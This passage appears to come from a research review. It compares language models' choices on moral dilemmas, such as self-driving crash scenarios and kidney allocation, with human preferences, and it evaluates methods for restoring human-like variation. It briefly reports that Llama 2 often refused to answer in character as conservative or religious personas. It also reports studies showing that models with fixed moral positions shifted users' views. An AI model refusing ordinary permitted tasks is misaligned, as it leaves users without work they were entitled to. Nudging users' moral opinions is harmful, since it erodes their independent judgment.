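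On these four attributes, GPT-4o's distance from the rules is about 0.3, compared with about 0.7 for people. Its exaggerated preference for humans over pets and its weak preference for the young bring it closer to the rules, but they increase its distance from people as Ahmad and Takemoto measure it. The Claude models are further from the rules than people are, even without a value for age. Their preferences for women and for large people are therefore hard to defend by either standard.

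The commission could not settle how much the number of people saved should count. It rejected sacrificing one person to save several others, on the principle that nobody may treat an innocent person merely as an instrument. But it thought that programming cars to minimise casualties might be justifiable if this lowered the risk for every road user equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but is in everyone's interest at the time. When several people are already in immediate danger, the commission thought it reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest, but its members didn't fully agree and called for further study. GPT-4 almost always chooses to save the larger group, with an AMCE above 0.9, on a question that divided the commission.

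The rules don't prove that human preferences are the wrong target. A small panel in one country wrote them, and the Moral Machine's visitors clearly favoured the young when they had to choose. However, most of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment when it was an option, so the panel's position on personal features may be closer to public opinion than the forced choices suggest.

None of this applies to a model that reports or simulates people's opinions. If people favour women in a survey, a simulation of that survey should favour them just as strongly, whether or not the preference is defensible.

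### Advice to users

A chatbot that gives moral advice leaves the decision to its users, but it can still change how much they disagree. Suppose a share $h$ of people favour A, the model recommends A in a share $q$ of its answers, and a share $f$ of people, regardless of their own view, adopt whatever it recommends. The new share who favour A is

$$h' = (1-f)\,h + f\,q$$

If the model matches people, $q$ equals $h$ and opinion doesn't change. If it always recommends A and 30% of people follow it, an 80% majority grows to 86%, and a 55% majority grows to 68.5%. Uniform advice therefore shifts opinion most on dilemmas where people are closely divided.

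Matching human strength would preserve the overall balance of opinion, but on a question that splits people 55 to 45, 45% of users would get the opposite advice from the rest, for no reason connected with their situation. Explaining both sides avoids this and gives users something to think about before they decide.

There is some evidence that models can change people's moral views. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave one version of GPT-4o deontological principles (judging actions by moral rules) and another utilitarian principles (judging them by overall well-being). In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

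People moved towards the principles of the version they had talked to. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were smaller but still clear, at 0.53 and 0.73.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group who judged the dilemmas without a model. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and restrictions on gun ownership. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological version strengthened people's deontological inclination, which lowered their willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies. The utilitarian version had no such effect on any of them.

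These experiments show that a model with a fixed moral position can influence people, but not that exaggeration makes the influence stronger, because Lyu and colleagues never varied how firmly or how often a model favoured one side. Both versions argued for their principles in conversation, so the arguments may have persuaded people more than the uniformity of the answers did. The comparison group had no conversation, so we can't tell whether a model that explained both sides would have changed people's views less. Testing the effect of exaggeration would require versions of a model that favour the same side in, say, 60%, 80% and 95% of their answers, and one that presents both sides.

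## Attempts to restore human variation

A simulated survey needs answers that split the way people's answers do, so researchers have tried to restore the missing variation. The simplest methods change how a model's answers are sampled or what its prompt contains, while others train the model further on human choices. Making answers more varied is easy, but it is difficult to add variation on dilemmas where people disagree without weakening the preferences they share.

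### Raising the temperature

Temperature changes strength and spread together. Raising it from 1 to $T$ divides all log-odds by $T$, so it can exactly undo sharpening. But their ratios stay the same, so a model that gives pedestrians too much weight relative to pets does so at any temperature.

The next table applies a temperature of 2.2 to the AMCEs that Ahmad and Takemoto report, because a factor of 2.2 roughly fits GPT-4 on species, number and legal crossing. The calculation treats all dilemmas of one kind as alike and uses 0.9 for values reported as "above 0.9" and 0.5 for those reported as "above 0.5".

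| Side favoured by humans | Humans | GPT-4 | GPT-4, log-odds divided by 2.2 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, log-odds divided by 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| the larger group | 0.6 or 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.7 | 0.37 |
| legal crossing | 0.3 or 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| females | 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
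| the young | 0.5 | – | – | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| the fit | 0.2 | -0.1 | -0.05 | -0.1 | -0.05 |

GPT-4 would come close to people on the first three attributes, but its preference for pedestrians would still be more than twice as strong as theirs, and it would still slightly favour large people. The result is worse for GPT-4o, because the temperature that corrects its preference for humans over pets also halves its preference for larger groups, which already matched people's, and its preference for the young, which was already weaker than people's.

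A higher temperature can distort an AMCE that was correct. Model B in the earlier example has the human AMCE of 0.6 but no variation in its answers to each dilemma. Raising its temperature until its answers split 80 to 20 on every dilemma, as people's do, turns it into Model C and lowers its AMCE to 0.36.

The available settings add little variation in practice. When Dickerson and colleagues raised the temperature to 2 in their kidney study, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced gibberish. For the other eight models, their published shares imply that at most 7% of a model's answers went against its own majority answer, compared with 17% for people. For Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was zero. Five of the eight models gave more uniform answers at temperature 2 than at temperature 1. A higher temperature can't cause this by itself, and with only ten runs per model, it may be chance.

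A high temperature can also remove preferences that people and models share, as it did with Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the test with eight patient profiles, the model at temperature 1 always chose a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks. At temperature 2 it chose this patient half the time, and every other profile also won between 46% and 53% of its comparisons. Random answers would produce these results, but so would always answering "Patient A", because the researchers swapped the two descriptions in half of the comparisons.

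Avoiding very low temperatures helps. In an earlier version of their study, Russo and colleagues compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on the everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The gap between models' and people's shares of "acceptable" verdicts was smaller at temperature 1 for all ten models, but most of it remained, with the average falling from 0.35 to 0.29.

### Disabling parts of the model at random

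Dropout adds randomness inside the model rather than when the answer is drawn. *Dropouts in Confidence* randomly switched off 5% or 10% of the attention weights, which determine how much each word of the dilemma affects how the model processes the others. Unlike temperature, this can change which answer is more probable.

At the 10% setting, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human AMCEs, seven moved further away and one stayed the same. Llama 3.1 70B's distance fell from 0.70 to 0.55, while Qwen2.5 14B's rose from 0.96 to 1.07.

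The largest improvements could have come from added randomness alone. Qwen3 1.7B's distance from people fell from 1.81 to 1.30, and Qwen2.5 3B's fell from 1.66 to 1.16. Both started further from people than a coin-flipper, whose distance is 1.1 to 1.2, so any change that made their choices more random would have brought them closer. This doesn't explain the improvement in Llama 3.1 70B, which was already much closer to people than a coin-flipper. Weakening its preferences may have helped because they were too strong.

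Dropout changed the models' average preferences but didn't add the kind of variation that people show, which is divided answers to a single dilemma. Total entropy rose mainly through mutual information, while conditional entropy, which reflects that division, hardly changed. Since the two answers were "1" and "2", some of the added entropy may just mean that the models relied less on one of these labels.

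### Answering as different people

If human variation comes from differences between people, a model might reproduce it by answering in the role of many different people. Kim, Kwon and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), using 14 personas in seven opposing pairs, such as older and younger, or conservative and progressive. They put a sentence like "You are a progressive person" before each of 10,000 crash dilemmas and compared the answers of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B with those of the matching groups of Moral Machine visitors.

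Political personas changed GPT-4o's answers most. The distance between its conservative and progressive AMCEs was 0.48 over all nine attributes, whereas conservative and progressive people differed little. Much of the change was in social status, where the conservative persona favoured people of higher status and the progressive persona favoured people of lower status. No human group in the comparison reversed the overall human preference on any attribute.

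Personas can therefore change the direction and relative weights of a model's preferences as well as their strength, but the changes often make the match with people worse. GPT-4o's progressive persona was at a distance of 1.16 from progressive people, about as far as random choices would be. Without a persona, GPT-4o was at a distance of 0.85 from people overall, and eight of its 14 personas were further than that from the groups they represented. GPT-3.5 did better, with 13 of its 14 personas closer to their groups than the model without a persona was to people overall.

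Some of the changes had little to do with the identity in the prompt. In GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, nearly every kind of persona tended to move preferences towards men, pets and the elderly. Kim and colleagues also found that Llama 2 often refused to answer in character. It gave usable answers to 93% of dilemmas without a persona, but only 7% as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person, so the AMCEs for those two personas are based on a small and possibly unusual selection of dilemmas.

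Even a set of personas with the right average can misrepresent people. Suppose conservatives and progressives each make up half of a population, and both groups spare people of higher status in 65% of choices. A model that spares them in 90% of choices with a conservative persona and 40% with a progressive one also averages 65%, so it matches the human AMCE of 0.3 and the human split between the two options. But it wrongly predicts that progressives more often spare people of lower status. By the variance formula for repeated answers, more than a quarter of the variation in the model's answers would come from politics, which explains none of the variation among these people.

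Using the characteristics of actual respondents doesn't solve the problem either. In one version of their test, Russo and colleagues sampled ages and genders from those Reddit users had stated. In another, they estimated each commenter's age, gender and political leaning from the forums where they had posted. The average gaps were 0.29 and 0.27, slightly larger than the 0.25 of the best GPT models without personas.

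### Panels of models

A panel relies on differences that already exist between models. Russo and colleagues took verdicts from their ten models in turn, then chose models at random if they needed more rounds. The panel's average gap was 0.22, compared with 0.25 for single models. This advantage may be even smaller than it seems, since an earlier version of their paper lists a gap of 0.23 for OpenAI's o1.

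The dilemmas are spread almost evenly over all levels of agreement, from an even split to unanimity, so on average about 75% of people give the majority verdict. A model that always gives the majority verdict therefore has an average gap of about 0.25. A model that flips a coin for every verdict has about the same gap, because it matches people on the evenly split dilemmas but not on those where most people agree. The best single models did no better than coin flips on this measure, and the panel did only slightly better.

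A panel of models mainly changes the spread of verdicts, and only on dilemmas where its members disagree. Its gap of about 0.3 on the most evenly divided dilemmas results when eight of ten models give the same verdict. Adding more models with similar views wouldn't narrow this gap.

### Sampling people's values

Russo and colleagues' own method, *Dynamic Moral Profiling*, varies the reasons that a model considers. It uses the 60 values that they identified in the comments and works in four steps:

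1. Count how often people mention each value across all their comments.
2. Estimate separate frequencies for each topic, keeping them fairly close to the overall ones. A Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that add up to one, controls how far they can depart.
3. For each verdict needed, draw a profile of a few values with weights, for example the three most prominent ones, from the frequencies for the dilemma's topic.
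4. Put the profile in the prompt and ask the model for a verdict and a justification based on it.

One answer might rest mostly on autonomy and the next on compassion, with each value appearing about as often as people appeal to it. Because different values may support different verdicts, the method can change the direction of the model's preferences and their relative weights, as well as the spread of its answers.

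Russo and colleagues report a 64.3% improvement in alignment, meaning that the average gap between the model and the panel shrank by that proportion, from 22 percentage points to 8. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The model's justifications also became more varied. The ten most common values made up 51.3% of mentions, down from 81.6%, though the share for people was still much lower, at 35.2%.

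Randomness alone can't explain the result, because a model that answered at random would do badly on the clear cases. The choice of values also mattered. Replacing the 60 values with six broad moral foundations, such as care and fairness, didn't shrink the gap.

The reported gaps are surprisingly small, however. Even a model with exactly the human probabilities would show an average gap of about 8 points by chance, and 8 to 10 points on the most divided dilemmas. The method's overall gap is close to what chance would produce, and its 5-point gap on the most divided dilemmas is smaller than chance would produce. One possible explanation is that the 5 points are an average in which errors in opposite directions cancel out, in which case the gap on a typical divided dilemma is larger.

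The value frequencies also came from all the comments in the dataset, including those on the test dilemmas. The result therefore doesn't show that the method works on a new kind of dilemma for which nobody has collected human reasons. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that users who get a single reply may still see only one view.

### Fine-tuning on human choices

Dickerson and colleagues trained models on people's decisions instead of changing the prompt. The decisions came from 132 people, who had each judged 40 different kidney cases. Each person's first 30 decisions were used for training, giving 3,960 examples, and the last ten were used for testing. The researchers fine-tuned four open models with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They did this once with two options and once with a coin flip as a third option.

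| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| *small neural network* | – | *77%* | – | *67%* |
| *decision tree* | – | *78%* | – | *64%* |

After fine-tuning, all four models predicted people's test decisions much more accurately. With two options, the share that Qwen3 14B predicted correctly rose from 58.03% to 76.67%, catching up with two simple statistical models trained only on these choices. Fine-tuning also partly corrected the direction and relative weights of the models' preferences. Before fine-tuning, the models chose the lighter drinker less often than people did and the patient with fewer dependents more often. Both shares were closer to people's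 afterwards.

A model can become more accurate without its answers varying as people's do. Always siding with the majority is the most accurate policy, so a model could reach 76.67% accuracy while giving the same answer to a case every time. Because Dickerson and colleagues gave each person randomly generated cases, a test case generally has no split in human answers to compare with the model's.

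None of the models chose to flip a coin before fine-tuning, but all of them did afterwards. However, more than 60% of their coin flips were on decisions where the person had chosen a patient, and they chose a patient in more than 75% of the decisions where the person had flipped a coin. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the models more indecisive without teaching them when people are undecided.

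Checking whether the tuned models flip a coin in the same decisions as people may be too harsh a test. If everyone flipped a coin in a random 20% of decisions, a model that reproduced this perfectly would also flip in 20% of decisions, but 80% of its flips would be in decisions where the person didn't flip, and it would miss 80% of the human flips. People spread their coin flips fairly evenly over the 14 fixed pairs in the earlier experiment, so part of the mismatch may be unavoidable. A fairer test would compare how often people and the tuned models flip a coin on those pairs.

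### Training on answer shares

Dickerson and colleagues suggest that models may need training that explicitly matches the distribution of human choices. In its simplest form, a developer would take dilemmas with a known human share $h$ for one option and train the model's probability $p$ to minimise

$$L = -h\ln p - (1-h)\ln(1-p)$$

This objective is minimised at $p = h$, so it doesn't favour unanimity, whereas a reward for matching individual answers does. Training on shares could in principle correct direction, strength, spread and relative weights together, because all of them follow from getting the probability right in each dilemma.

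Fine-tuning on individual choices has the same target as training on known shares, though known shares make that target less noisy. If 55 of 100 people choose patient A and the model trains on all 100 answers with the usual next-word penalty, its average penalty is exactly $L$. The kidney study may therefore have needed more answers per case, or a test of the resulting probabilities, rather than a different objective. Still, the right objective doesn't guarantee the right spread in practice. The version of Tulu 3 with extra training on the World Values Survey gave answers with only half the human spread.

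Most of the closest published work on moral dilemmas has other aims, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* addresses cases that divide people. It compares models' responses with people's responses to pairs of actions and personal stories from the Scruples research project, and finds poor agreement in ambiguous cases. Neither task involves forced choices between lives, so the study provides no AMCEs.

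*MoralReason* (2025) describes models that were each trained by reinforcement learning to follow one moral theory. On unfamiliar dilemmas, with prompts that mentioned no theory, the utilitarian and deontological models clearly shifted towards their own theory and away from the others. Training for virtue ethics worked less well. This is evidence that training can change the direction of a model's moral choices, but training towards one theory narrows the range of views instead of reproducing the range found among people.

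*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses a test closer to the Moral Machine. It compares two fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o with people's combined judgments about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or others. But one version was trained to have "rational" preferences and the other "moral" ones, so neither learned from the shares of people who chose each option.

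No published study appears to have trained a model on Moral Machine answer shares and then measured the model's AMCEs. There is enough data to do this for simple dilemmas, since each of the 648 dilemmas between one person and one pet probably has well over a thousand human answers. A convincing test would leave some characters out of the training, compare the model's split with the human split on each new dilemma, and measure all nine AMCEs again. This would show whether the model had learned how people's answers divide or had only memorised the shares.
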